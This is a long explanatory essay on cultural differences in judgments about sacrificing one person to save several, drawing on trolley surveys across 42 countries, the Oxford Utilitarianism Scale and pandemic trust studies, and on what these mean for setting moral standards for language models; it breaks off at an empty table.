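# Cultural differences over sacrificing some people to save others, and the moral standards of global AI

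## What is a sacrificial judgment, and why would an AI system need a standard for one?

A sacrificial dilemma is a case in which harming one or a few people would save a larger number. A sacrificial judgment is a verdict that someone may, should, or must not do the harm in such a case. Philosophers have argued over these cases since the 1960s, and psychologists have put them to many thousands of people, whose answers differ from country to country. Researchers now put the same cases to AI systems, mainly large language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT. Companies offer these programs worldwide, so a single program may give answers to people who disagree about these cases.

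In the best-known case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a lever would divert it onto a track where it would kill one. Suppose a user describes this to a chatbot and asks, "Should I pull the lever?" The response may be a yes, a no, a survey of the arguments or a refusal. Either the developers chose that response, or it resulted from training they did for other purposes.

There is some evidence of the latter, in answers that vary in ways nobody writing a moral standard would choose. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the question to four OpenAI models in several wordings, a hundred times each. When asked "Should I pull the lever?" and told to reply yes or no, GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time. When asked whether pulling it was "morally permissible", it answered yes 99% of the time. Most of the gap came from refusals (21% of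 replies to the first wording) and replies with no clear answer (48%). Nine days earlier, the identical prompt had produced 30% yes from the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects a change in the safety filters or other software around the model.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current chatbot would reply. The worry Himmelreich draws from them is less likely to become outdated. All four strongly favoured pulling the lever in the trolley case once the wording no longer triggered refusals, and such a default is "delivered uniformly, and at scale, to users inclined to defer to it".

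Himmelreich thinks a model's refusal to answer is no evidence of its moral stance, since whether it refuses depends on how the question is phrased. *CORDA* (2026), a set of test questions on moral reasoning for language models, instead scores a refusal as choosing the outcome that follows if nobody acts, on the ground that inaction has foreseeable consequences too. *CORDA*'s rule suits a program that controls the lever, because five people die if it refuses, while Himmelreich's suits a program that is only talking to the person who holds the lever, because that person can still decide without its help.

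### Switch, Loop and Footbridge

Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem as a thought experiment in a 1967 essay on abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson and others added variants, changing one detail at a time to find out which details matter morally. Three of the variants recur throughout the research. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, showed these three to website visitors, with pictures and a short text about a man in blue standing near a runaway boxcar.

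In Switch, the man can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will hit one person instead of five. In Loop, he can also divert it, but this side track curves back towards the five. One person is standing on it, and the boxcar will grind to a halt when it hits that person. In Footbridge there is no side track. The man is on a bridge beside a large stranger, and if he pushes the stranger onto the rails, the body will slow the boxcar enough to spare the five. (The text specifies that the man in blue is too light to do the job himself.)

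In each case one person dies and five are saved, but the role of that death differs. In Switch the death is a side effect, which the man foresees but doesn't need. If the single person vanished, the boxcar would roll down an empty track and the plan would work even better. In Footbridge the plan would fail without the stranger, whose body is the means of saving the others. Footbridge also requires the man to lay hands on the stranger, which psychologists call personal force. Awad and colleagues name both differences as reasons why people accept Switch more readily.

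Loop separates the two, since the man only flips a switch but needs someone to be standing on the track. Although that ought to make it a clear case of using a person, many people find it hard to say whether the man intends the death or merely foresees it. Survey responses to Loop usually fall between those to the other two cases.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, gives the distinction its moral weight. It holds that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a foreseen side effect of a good act, if the good is great enough and the harm is neither the aim nor the means. The doctrine therefore permits Switch and forbids Footbridge.

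Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone equally. Deontological theories hold that duties and rights forbid some acts even when those acts would produce a better result. Researchers commonly apply these two labels to people's answers. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, for example, classes a yes as a utilitarian judgment and a no as a deontological one in both Switch and Footbridge. In Switch, this misclassifies some people, because a firm believer in double effect would approve of flipping the switch and be counted as a utilitarian. So a "utilitarian answer" means only the answer that saves more people, whatever the person's reason.

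### What trolley cases leave out

Even in Footbridge, approving of the push does not necessarily show the equal concern for everyone that utilitarianism requires. Several earlier studies found that people who approve of it score higher on measures of psychopathy. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) explains this puzzle by dividing utilitarianism into two dimensions. The first, instrumental harm, permits harming innocent people when doing so serves the greater good. The second, impartial beneficence, requires people to give a distant stranger's welfare the same weight as their own or their family's, and to make sacrifices accordingly. Kahane and colleagues regard impartial beneficence as the philosophical core of utilitarianism.

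A trolley case tests only the permissive part. The man in blue gives up nothing of his own, and all six people at risk are strangers nearby, so he doesn't have to choose between someone he loves and someone far away. A person can endorse the push and never give to charity, or be horrified by it and give away half their income.

The team built a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS), to measure both parts. They collected statements from the psychological and philosophical literature and cut them down to 94. Eleven moral philosophers, among them the utilitarian Peter Singer and several opponents of the theory, rated and criticised these statements, and the team reduced the list to 77. Next, 960 people recruited online rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The team ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items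 people tend to answer alike, and discarded items that belonged to no group, which left four groups. They dropped one about traditional morality, because many people who reject utilitarianism also reject strict sexual or retributive rules, and one about lying and promises, because hardly anyone thinks a lie is never allowed. The final scale has nine items, five on impartial beneficence and four on instrumental harm.

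Two items from each subscale, in paraphrase, give the flavour:

- Impartial beneficence: if giving up one's own leg is the only way to save another person's life in an emergency, morality requires it. It is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need when it could go to causes that help others effectively.
- Instrumental harm: torturing an innocent person is permissible if that would yield the information needed to stop a bomb from killing hundreds. If a short period of political oppression is the only way to secure the people's overall well-being, then the oppression should go ahead.

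Researchers who use the *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* average its two sets of items separately, and the results justify this. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between the two scores was .04 in the first sample and .14 in a second online sample of 282 people. At .14, one score accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. Among 81 people working or studying in moral philosophy, however, the correlation was .75.

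A theory would produce that difference, because someone who has thought utilitarianism through and accepts it accepts both parts together, while most people have never encountered the two as parts of one theory. The expert sample calls for some caution, though. Graduate students made up 56% of it, and Kahane and colleagues deliberately recruited from groups leaning towards utilitarianism and groups leaning against it, which tends to raise a correlation. The data also can't establish that studying philosophy leads people to connect the two attitudes. The link was about as strong among the graduate students as among their seniors, so the subject may attract people who already hold both attitudes or neither.

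The two dimensions are also less separate than the summary implies. People who scored high on instrumental harm were no more impartial than others in dilemmas about charity and self-sacrifice, as the two-part account predicts. But people who scored high on impartial beneficence did find pushing the stranger somewhat less wrong (a correlation of .21, against .32 for instrumental harm, a difference that was not statistically significant). Kahane and colleagues call this puzzling because their earlier work had found no such link, and they suggest that the third-person wording of the dilemmas may be responsible. A score on one dimension is still a poor guide to the score on the other. Whether the nine items measure the same things once translated is a separate problem.

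Anyone testing an AI system therefore needs more than one score. A model could answer trolley dilemmas much as ordinary people do and still tell users that they owe a kidney to a stranger. Some tests already combine measures. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), which examines how language models judge alone and in groups, used both the OUS and trolley-type dilemmas.

### Targets and baselines

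An alignment target is the standard of conduct or judgment that developers train a system towards and test it against. OpenAI has published one, called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as such a target and concedes that OpenAI's models do not yet fully meet it. The essay also argues that even a very clever model could not work out the right behaviour from a goal like "be helpful and safe" alone, because intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has an objective test, but cannot settle which trade-offs to make between values. Sacrificial dilemmas are an especially clear example of such a trade-off.

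A human baseline, by contrast, is the set of human scores with which a tester compares a model's answers. The 282 people in the second OUS sample averaged 3.65 on impartial beneficence and 3.31 on instrumental harm, both a little below the midpoint of 4. These two averages become a baseline when a tester gives the same nine items to a language model and compares its averages with them.

A baseline is a record of what some group of people said, while a target is a decision about how a machine should behave. A baseline does not determine a target, but the two are easily confused. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, tested GPT as an aid to legal decisions in the trolley problem and similar dilemmas and found a pronounced mismatch with the choices of human subjects. They called the mismatch misalignment, which treats the human subjects as the standard rather than as a comparison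 group.

### Answering, advising and acting

A standard for sacrificial judgments also has to specify which of an AI system's activities it covers. Answering a general question about ethics, advising a person who is about to act, and taking the action itself carry different risks, so a rule that suits one may be a bad rule for another.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer moral questions with relevant context, including laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, generally "without taking a stance". But the Spec also says that a model should state plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. And if a user asks whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer, the approved reply is "Yes". This is a sacrificial judgment in miniature, weighing a small harm to one person against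 a catastrophe, and the Spec treats it as morally unambiguous. So even under a policy of neutrality, someone has to decide which trade-offs are open questions. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026. The summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions teenagers, false premises and the limits of a model's capabilities, but not moral questions.

Advice is harder to keep neutral, because the person asking has to do something next. It also differs in content, since an act can be permissible without being what one ought to do. A model can therefore call the push permissible and decline to recommend it without contradicting itself. In Himmelreich's tests of Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini answered yes 92% of the time when asked whether pushing was morally permissible, but 7% of the time when asked whether the user should push. This is weak evidence that the model draws the distinction,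 because in Switch it kept answering yes even when the prompt swapped the meanings of yes and no. GPT-4o's reluctance to recommend pulling the lever is no better evidence. Himmelreich attributes it to the advisory wording "Should I", but GPT-4o answered yes every time when the prompt described the scenario in full instead of just naming it.

An AI system may also act, either as an agent (a program that carries out tasks using other software) or as a tool that allocates something scarce. In a hospital with too few ventilators, choosing which new patient gets the last free machine withholds help from the others. Taking a machine from a patient who is already on it, so that it can save two other people one after the other, harms that patient and is fully a sacrificial dilemma. It is closer to Switch than to Footbridge, because saving the others requires the machine, not the patient's death.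 A program that made this choice would apply the same rule in every hospital that installed it.

OpenAI's Model Spec leans towards restraint. It asks for extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and says that a model should default to inaction when two of its highest-level rules conflict, which include prohibitions on causing direct physical harm to people. Read literally, this would stop a model from pulling the lever, though the drafters may not have had such a case in mind. Yet OpenAI's own models, asked in the abstract, nearly always called pulling it permissible. A developer could defend a model that calls the act permissible but doesn't do it, because the model may have the facts wrong, nobody may have authorised it to make the choice, and every copy would share the same error. But the five people on the main track die under that rule, so a developer who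 adopts it has taken a side in the dilemma.

The public may care more about who makes a sacrificial decision than about which option is chosen. In an experiment reported in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants judging the trolley case paid more attention to whether a human or an AI had decided than to which option was taken, and they disliked having an AI decide at all.

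## How far do countries differ in accepting harm to one person to save several?

In every country where researchers have put the trolley cases to a large sample, more people accept diverting the trolley in Switch than pushing the stranger in Footbridge. But the share who accept each act varies a good deal between countries. In Switch, for example, it is 82% in Germany and 58% in China.

Both percentages come from the survey by Awad and colleagues, the largest of its kind when it appeared. The team ran it on the Moral Machine, a website built to ask the public about self-driving cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, visitors who chose "Classic" mode saw Switch, Loop and Footbridge in random order and were asked each time, "What should the man in blue do?" The site worked out each visitor's country from their IP address. The team kept only visitors who had answered all three cases, and only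 countries with at least 200 such visitors, which left 70,000 people in 42 countries.

### The shared order

On average across the 42 countries, 81% of people chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In every country, Switch had the most support and Footbridge the least.

Earlier evidence for this order was thinner. Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, covered the three cases in 19 countries. According to Awad and colleagues' summary, Switch was more popular than Loop in 17 of the 19, though the difference was statistically significant in only 11. In the two exceptions, a median of 39 people answered each case. With so few people, chance would reverse a true gap of nine points about one time in six, so the exceptions are weak evidence against a universal order. The drop from Loop to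 Footbridge is larger and therefore easier to detect, and it was significant in 16 of the 19 countries.

People in different countries could rank the cases in the same order for different reasons. Respondents in one region might object to Footbridge because it uses the victim as a means, and respondents in another because it requires force. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) tested these two factors separately in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. They repeated two American experiments from 2009 through 140 laboratories in 45 countries, and 27,502 people finished the survey. Each person read one of six trolley cases and rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable), then did the same for a matching story about a speedboat and people drowning in the sea. The team sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters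 taken from an earlier study of choices about self-driving cars.

To isolate force, the team compared two versions of Footbridge. In one, the agent shoves the man off the bridge with a pole. In the other, the agent flips a switch that drops him through a trapdoor. His body stops the trolley in both, so only the use of force differs. People in all three clusters found the pole less acceptable:

| Cluster | Drop in rating (9-point scale) | Cohen's d |
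|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Southern | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Western | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Values between 0.2 and 0.5 conventionally count as small to medium. The Western effect is the smallest of the three, though the margins of error overlap. People outside the West therefore share the aversion to force, which psychologists first measured in Americans.

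The same design also isolates the effect of using someone as a means. Ordinary Switch and the trapdoor version of Footbridge both require only flicking a switch, but the trapdoor plan relies on the victim's body to stop the trolley. People in every cluster rated the trapdoor version less acceptable (d = 0.41 in the Eastern, 0.64 in the Southern and 0.70 in the Western cluster). So using someone as a means and using force each lower acceptance in all three clusters. Pushing the victim by hand rather than with a pole made no detectable difference.

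Awad and colleagues infer from the universal order that basic cognitive processes produce it, rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), a University College London study comparing English and Chinese participants, objects that they gave no evidence for this. The objection is fair. Bago and colleagues point out that every culture has rules about violence. If all those rules condemn shoving a man to his death more strongly than diverting a vehicle, norms alone could produce the same order in 42 countries.

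### An unsettled finding about force and intention

The American experiments had also found that the two factors reinforce each other, so that using a person as a means seemed much worse when the agent also did it by force. Bago and colleagues tested this with Switch, Loop, Footbridge and a fourth case, in which the agent knocks a man off a narrow footbridge while running to reach a switch. That case involves force but does not use the man as a means, so the four cases cover every combination of the two factors.

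In the Western cluster, combining the two factors lowered acceptance by 1.23 points more than the sum of their separate effects. In the Southern cluster, the extra drop was 1.00 point. In the Eastern cluster, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is close to zero.

The study provides almost no evidence on whether Eastern respondents combine the two factors in this way. The team measured its evidence with Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it doesn't. It decided in advance to count a factor above 10 as strong evidence for the effect, a factor below one tenth as strong evidence that there was none, and anything in between as inconclusive. The Western result was about 150 billion. The Southern result was 9.4, just short of the threshold, and would have passed it under a slightly different starting assumption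 about the size of the effect. The Eastern result was 0.6, which means that the data were less than twice as probable without the effect as with it.

Small samples are one likely reason. After exclusions, this part of the study had 2,971 people in the Western cluster but only 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern. The paper is inconsistent about its target sample size. In one place the target is 1,800 people per cluster, which only the Western sample met. In another it is 1,800 for each of the four cases in each cluster, or 7,200 per cluster, which none of the samples met.

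The exclusions had removed 80.6% of everyone who finished the survey. The most common reason was that people already knew about dilemmas of this kind (53%). Others failed attention checks, answered in a language that wasn't their own, had technical problems or found the material confusing. Confusion was about twice as common in the Eastern cluster (19%) as in the Western one (9%), perhaps because the original authors wrote some of the stories for Americans.

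When the team included people who already knew the dilemmas, the Southern evidence became overwhelming. The Eastern estimate moved to 0.85 points in the same direction as the Western one, but its Bayes factor of 2.9 was still inconclusive. With nobody excluded, the Eastern evidence became strong too. In the speedboat stories, however, the effect stayed unclear in both clusters whichever exclusion rule the team used. It is therefore still an open question whether force and intention reinforce each other everywhere, and the Eastern result doesn't prove a cultural difference.

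The separate effects of force and of intention are much better supported. They appeared in all three clusters and in both kinds of story, both with the strict exclusions and without any exclusions.

Bago and colleagues also gave their participants the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Ratings of the sacrifices correlated at .40 to .45 with instrumental harm, but at only .05 to .20 with impartial beneficence. This fits the argument of Kahane and colleagues that trolley cases mainly test people's willingness to permit harm, and extends it well beyond the English-speaking samples used to develop the scale. The national rates for Switch and Footbridge are therefore a poor guide to how much people in those countries think they owe to strangers.

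### How far apart the levels are

Countries that rank the dilemmas in the same order can still differ in how many people accept the sacrifice. *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020), the Max Planck Society's press release on the 42-country survey, gives some of the national figures. In Switch, 82% of respondents in Germany accepted the sacrifice. Most Western countries were close to that figure, and only some East Asian countries were noticeably lower. Countries differed more in Footbridge, where 66% of respondents in Vietnam accepted pushing the stranger, compared with 49% in Germany and 32% in China.

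A spread like this can arise by chance when some countries have only a few hundred respondents, so Awad and colleagues checked whether it was smaller among countries with more respondents. National differences in the gap between answers to Switch and Loop faded as samples grew, which suggests that most of those differences were noise. The gap between Loop and Footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied more among countries with large samples than among those with small ones. The team concluded that culture strongly influences answers to Footbridge.

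A chart in the same paper ranks the countries of each continent by their average acceptance across the three cases. In Europe, Czechia and Britain rank highest and Austria and Belarus lowest, with Russia fourth from last. The United States ranks highest in the Americas. Vietnam ranks highest of the ten Asian countries, followed by Israel, Turkey and India, and the last three are Japan, Taiwan and China.

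Familiar comparisons between East and West overstate the gap because researchers have most often compared the United States with China or Japan. In these rankings, the United States is among the Western countries most willing to sacrifice one person to save several, while China and Japan are among the least willing in Asia. Comparing Germany with Vietnam on Footbridge reverses the gap, since the share of people willing to push is 17 points higher in Vietnam than in Germany. In China it is 17 points lower than in Germany.

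There is better evidence that acceptance of such harm is low in China in particular. In 2012 the philosophers Henrik Ahlenius and Torbjörn Tännsjö published a survey of the United States, Russia and China that used random samples of 1,000 people. The table shows its results, as quoted in two later papers, beside the figures from the Moral Machine.

| Country | Switch | Footbridge | Who answered |
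|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% | Website visitors |
| Germany | 82% | 49% | Website visitors |
| Vietnam | not published in the release | 66% | Website visitors |
| China | 58% | 32% | Website visitors |
| United States | 81% | 39% | Random sample |
| Russia | 63% | not quoted | Random sample |
| China | 52% | 22% | Random sample |

In the random samples, acceptance of the sacrifice was 29 points higher in the United States than in China in Switch, and 17 points higher in Footbridge. On the Moral Machine, it was 24 points higher in Germany than in China in Switch, and 17 points higher in Footbridge. The gap between China and these Western countries is therefore widest in Switch, which most Westerners find easy, even though responses vary most worldwide in Footbridge.

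Smaller studies have found similar differences. In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford gave British and Chinese participants a laboratory version of the problem with money at stake and real consequences. The Chinese participants were less willing to sacrifice one for five and less likely to judge it right. Because the consequences were real, this gap is harder to dismiss as an effect of hypothetical questions. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* asked 94 English and 94 Chinese adults how likely they would be to act, on a scale from 0 to 100. The Chinese group said they were less likely to flip the switch themselves, but the two groups did not clearly differ over pushing the man off the bridge. Nor did they differ much when asked how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice acceptable.

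Two samples of 94 people can't establish much about England or China, and these two also differed in age and sex. The English participants were 40 on average and the Chinese 27, and women made up half of the English group and two thirds of the Chinese one.

The Russian evidence is less consistent. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* (Arutyunova, Alexandrov and Hauser, 2016) compared 327 Russians with 332 people from the United States, Britain and Canada. Participants read 30 stories in which someone sacrifices one person to save five, and rated each from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Both groups judged harm to be worse when it was a means rather than a side effect, when it involved physical contact, and when it resulted from acting rather than failing to act. The Westerners were more permissive overall, but on the paper's figures, culture accounted for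 only about 3% of the variation between individuals, age group for about the same, and gender for about 2%.

The same paper reports that Western men were more permissive than Russian men, while Western and Russian women did not differ. The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the test of whether the cultural gap depended on gender was not statistically significant. Awad and colleagues add that the 2012 survey, which had a larger sample, did not confirm the gap between Russians and Westerners. But if the percentages quoted from the survey are right, it did find a gap on Switch, which 63% of Russians and 81% of Americans accepted.

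In 2023 Natalie Gold reviewed 14 cross-cultural studies of trolley problems and called the evidence "rather mixed", though she thought real differences were plausible. The results vary partly because researchers ask different questions. Some ask whether an act is permissible, some whether a character should do it, and some whether the participant would do it. In a 2015 experiment by Gold and others, 85% of people said they would act, but only 65% judged it permissible. This 20-point gap within one group is nearly as large as the gap between Germany and China in Switch. Comparisons are therefore safest within a survey that asked everyone the same question.

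Countries differed substantially in the Moral Machine survey, but they rarely had opposite majorities. Even in China, which had the lowest overall acceptance of any Asian country, more than half of respondents accepted the sacrifice in Switch. Majorities did conflict in Footbridge, where two thirds of respondents were in favour in Vietnam and two thirds were against in China. In the University of Exeter's press release on the survey, *Perception of when its acceptable to sacrifice one person*, Awad said it was hard to tell whether such differences were big enough to require different rules for machines in different countries.

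### Who answered, and in what language

None of the 42 national figures represents a country's whole population, because the respondents were people who came across a popular website and chose to use it. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32, 73% had been to college, and 36% were all three. They also leaned left and were not very religious.

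This probably raised the acceptance rates. Arutyunova and colleagues found that men accept sacrifice more than women, and younger people more than older ones, in both Russia and the West. The rates for China in the table fit that pattern, since the website's visitors accepted sacrifice more often than the random sample did, by 6 points in Switch and 10 points in Footbridge. The two surveys also differed in date and wording, so the sample may not explain the whole gap. Awad and colleagues offer two explanations for their high Footbridge average of 51%: acceptance of such sacrifices has been rising for decades and is highest among people born after 1990, and other features of their sample may have raised it further.

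If the website had attracted the same sort of person everywhere, the measured levels of acceptance would be too high, but the differences between countries might still be accurate. That isn't guaranteed, because a young graduate is fairly ordinary in some countries and part of a small elite in others.

Bago and colleagues studied a different but equally narrow group, recruited mostly through university participant pools and online platforms that pay people to take surveys. The average age was 26, and 65% of those who finished were women, almost the reverse of the Moral Machine's ratio of men to women. This difference makes the agreement between the two studies more convincing. Both men and women, whether playing on a website or taking part in university research, object more to sacrifices that use the victim or require force. But nearly all the participants in both studies were young, educated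 and online.

Whole regions are missing too. The 42 countries include 24 in Europe and none in Africa. The Moral Machine's text was available in Arabic, but no Arab country reached the required 200 respondents.

Language is a further problem with the figures that make Asia look so varied. Earlier experiments had found that people give more utilitarian answers when they read a dilemma in a second language, so Bago and colleagues excluded everyone who wasn't a native speaker. The Moral Machine had no such rule, and its ten languages did not include Vietnamese, Hebrew, Turkish or Hindi. Vietnam, Israel, Turkey and India have the highest acceptance in Asia, while people in the six countries below them could mostly read the cases in a language of their own. Vietnam's 66% may therefore be partly an effect of reading in English or another foreign language. But the pattern may also be a coincidence,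 since Denmark and Greece had no version in their own languages either and rank low in Europe. Until someone repeats the survey in Vietnamese, the figure is a weak basis for claims about Vietnamese morality.

### Small-scale societies

Online surveys cannot reach people who don't read a national language or use the internet. A few researchers have studied these people in person, with less uniform results. According to Arutyunova and colleagues, an earlier study found that rural Maya, like Western respondents, judged harm as a means to be worse than harm as a side effect, but that they did not judge harmful actions to be worse than harmful omissions. This exception matters because one of the main reasons for leaving the switch alone is the idea that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

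The Yali are small-scale farmers in the highlands of Papua, Indonesia. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* (2021) describes a study in which 109 Yali were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person for five in a trolley-type dilemma. Some of the Yali explained that the dead person's relatives would seek revenge, possibly on the family of the person who acted or on the whole village. Michał Białek, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that a refusal could therefore be a cold calculation of harms and benefits. Psychologists would usually score such a refusal as a deontological judgment, even though the person may have been comparing the likely deaths from each choice.

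Winking and Koster, in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, reported the opposite result in another farming population, horticulturalists in Nicaragua, who showed high acceptance of sacrifice. So the Yali result can't represent small-scale societies in general, and two communities that both grow their own food may differ over the trolley problem as much as any two countries in the Moral Machine experiment.

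## How far do countries differ over impartial help to strangers?

Trolley surveys can't show how far countries differ over impartial help to strangers, because people's attitudes to sacrifice and to impartial help are only weakly related, in other languages as well as in English. *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of .13 between instrumental harm and impartial beneficence among 15,420 people in Latin America who took the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale (OUS). *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* (Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations of .04 and .07 in two samples in Germany. So even if most people in a country would refuse to push the stranger off the bridge, they might think they owe foreigners a great deal or nothing.

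There is much less evidence on impartial help than on trolley problems. The broadest study covers 22 countries, compared with 42 in the Moral Machine survey, and it measured trust in leaders rather than people's own views of what is right. The best survey of those views covers eight countries, and average OUS scores are available for only a few places.

### Trust in leaders during the pandemic

The 22-country study, *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett, Colombatto and colleagues, 2021), surveyed 23,929 people in November and December 2020. It included South Africa, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, whereas the 42-country trolley survey missed Africa and the Arab world. In most countries the samples matched the population fairly well in age and gender, though six had too few older people.

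Participants read statements by political leaders about five controversies of the time. Three involved instrumental harm:

- whether to give scarce ventilators to younger, healthier patients first;
- whether to consider easing a lockdown for the sake of overall well-being, at the risk of more deaths from the virus;
- whether to make people carry devices that track their movements.

The other two involved impartial beneficence, one about medicine developed in the participant's country and the other about protective equipment made there. In both, the choice was to send the supplies wherever they would do the most good or keep them for the country's own citizens.

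Each participant rated leaders who took the utilitarian side or leaders who took the opposite side. The ratings covered how trustworthy the leader seemed and whether the participant would trust the leader's advice on other issues. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

| Type of dilemma | Leader takes the utilitarian side | Leader takes the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental harm | 3.35 | 4.95 |
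| Impartial beneficence | 4.51 | 3.98 |

Endorsing harm reduced trust in a leader by 1.60 points, about three times the 0.53 points gained by endorsing impartial aid.

The team also used a measure with real consequences. They first had 100 Americans donate a total of $87.89 to UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children. Participants in the main study then voted for one of two leaders to take charge of the donation, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. Only 28% voted for the utilitarian leader when the two had disagreed about instrumental harm, compared with 60% when they had disagreed about impartial aid.

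Voters' preference for leaders who endorsed impartiality disappeared once Everett and colleagues adjusted for voters' backgrounds and their own views on each policy, but the dislike of leaders who endorsed harm remained. After the adjustment, the estimated vote for the utilitarian was 21% in the harm dilemmas and 50% in the aid dilemmas. The odds of choosing the utilitarian were still 3.9 times as high in the aid dilemmas, mostly because voters disliked the leaders who endorsed harm.

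The team had also planned a second, linear version of the voting analysis. It put the gap between the two kinds of dilemma at 18 percentage points, but the result missed their threshold for significance (p = .034). They then tried seven other models, all of which found a clear gap of between 19 and 32 points. Unlike the two planned models, these seven didn't account for the possibility that a different set of dilemmas would have given a different result, so they are good evidence about these five controversies but weaker evidence about pandemic dilemmas in general. Nearly half the participants failed a check on whether they had understood the voting task. The main analysis left them out, and including them made little difference.

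In all 22 countries, taking the utilitarian side helped a leader more in the aid dilemmas than in the harm dilemmas, by an average of about 2.1 points of trust. The difference was smallest in Israel, South Korea and China, and largest in Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. The ranking by votes was similar, with China, Israel and Canada at the bottom and Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the United States at the top.

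Some of this spread may reflect national policy during the pandemic. China, India, Israel, Singapore and South Korea had already made contact tracing compulsory, so a leader who defended it there was defending the status quo. The figure for these five countries combined was 1.13 points. Without the tracing dilemma, it rose to 1.55, still below the average for all 22 countries.

The figure would be above zero even in a country where people were indifferent to impartiality but distrusted leaders who endorsed harm, so a positive figure in every country does not show that impartial leaders gained trust in all of them. Everett and colleagues call Israel an outlier on impartial beneficence. They speculate that people see sharing supplies with other countries differently in a region with ongoing conflicts.

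Trusting a leader also differs from agreeing with the leader's proposal. A person may want their country to keep its masks and still think that a politician who says so is selfish. The analysis held people's own policy views constant, so it estimates how a leader's statement affects trust among people who hold the same view of the policy, not how many people in each country would send the masks abroad. The money in the voting task was going to an international charity, so a leader who would share medicine with the world may have seemed more trustworthy with that particular donation.

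### Protecting foreigners and paying for them

Bai, Gauri and Fiske (2021), in *Cosmopolitan morality trades off in-group for the world, separating benefits and protection*, studied moral cosmopolitanism, which they define as putting all humanity on a par with or ahead of one's fellow citizens. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 5,772 people in the United States, Guatemala, Colombia, Spain, Britain, Germany, China and Japan. Participants rated their own agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

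The answers to the nine statements fell into two groups in every country. Four statements were about harm to foreigners, for example that a terrorist attack is as bad elsewhere as at home. The other five were mostly about resources, for example that citizens should accept a lower standard of living if this increases global equality.

| | Harm to foreigners | Sharing resources |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.27 | 3.39 |
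| People above the midpoint of 3.5 | 95% | 46% |
| Lowest national average | Japan, 4.55 | United States, 2.93 |
| Highest national average | Spain, 5.66 | Spain, 4.01 |

On harm, these countries differ only in how strongly they agree. Even Japan's average is a full point above the midpoint. On resources, the average American opposes redistribution, while the average Spaniard favours it.

People differ more within each country than between countries, however. On the paper's figures, nationality accounts for about 6% of the variation between individuals in the resource scores, so knowing that someone is Spanish or American does little to predict how much that person thinks the rich world owes the poor. For harm to foreigners the share is about 15%, because people within each country mostly gave similar answers and Japan's lower average stands out.

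The gap between 95% and 46% also overstates how differently people think about harm and help, because the two sets of statements differ in how much people would have to give up. Someone can agree that a foreign hostage matters as much as a compatriot without giving anything up, and one of the four harm statements is about tasteless jokes. But three of the five resource statements explicitly require a lower standard of living. A fairer comparison would involve the same sacrifice to protect foreigners from harm as to make them better off. Bai and colleagues did expect resources to be the harder test, reasoning that redistribution necessarily takes something from the respondent's own country.

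Their results do support treating impartial help as separate from sacrifice. Scores on sharing resources correlated at .40 with impartial beneficence on the OUS and had no detectable relation to instrumental harm. The team also asked whether it is acceptable to push an immigrant in front of a trolley to save five fellow citizens. People who objected more strongly to harming foreigners were less willing to approve, but people's views on sharing resources were not related to their answers.

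Trust in leaders is a poor substitute for this kind of survey, as the American results show. In Everett and colleagues' voting task, Americans favoured impartial leaders over leaders who endorsed harm by one of the largest margins. Yet they were the least willing of the eight nations to share resources with the world. This may be because Americans strongly dislike leaders who endorse harm, or because they admire generosity in a leader without wanting to be generous themselves.

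### Scores on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

The OUS allows a more direct comparison with the trolley evidence. The Latin American averages appear in Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, a test of language models built on the scale. Here they are beside the English-language averages and those from two German samples:

| Sample | People | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
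|---|---|---|---|
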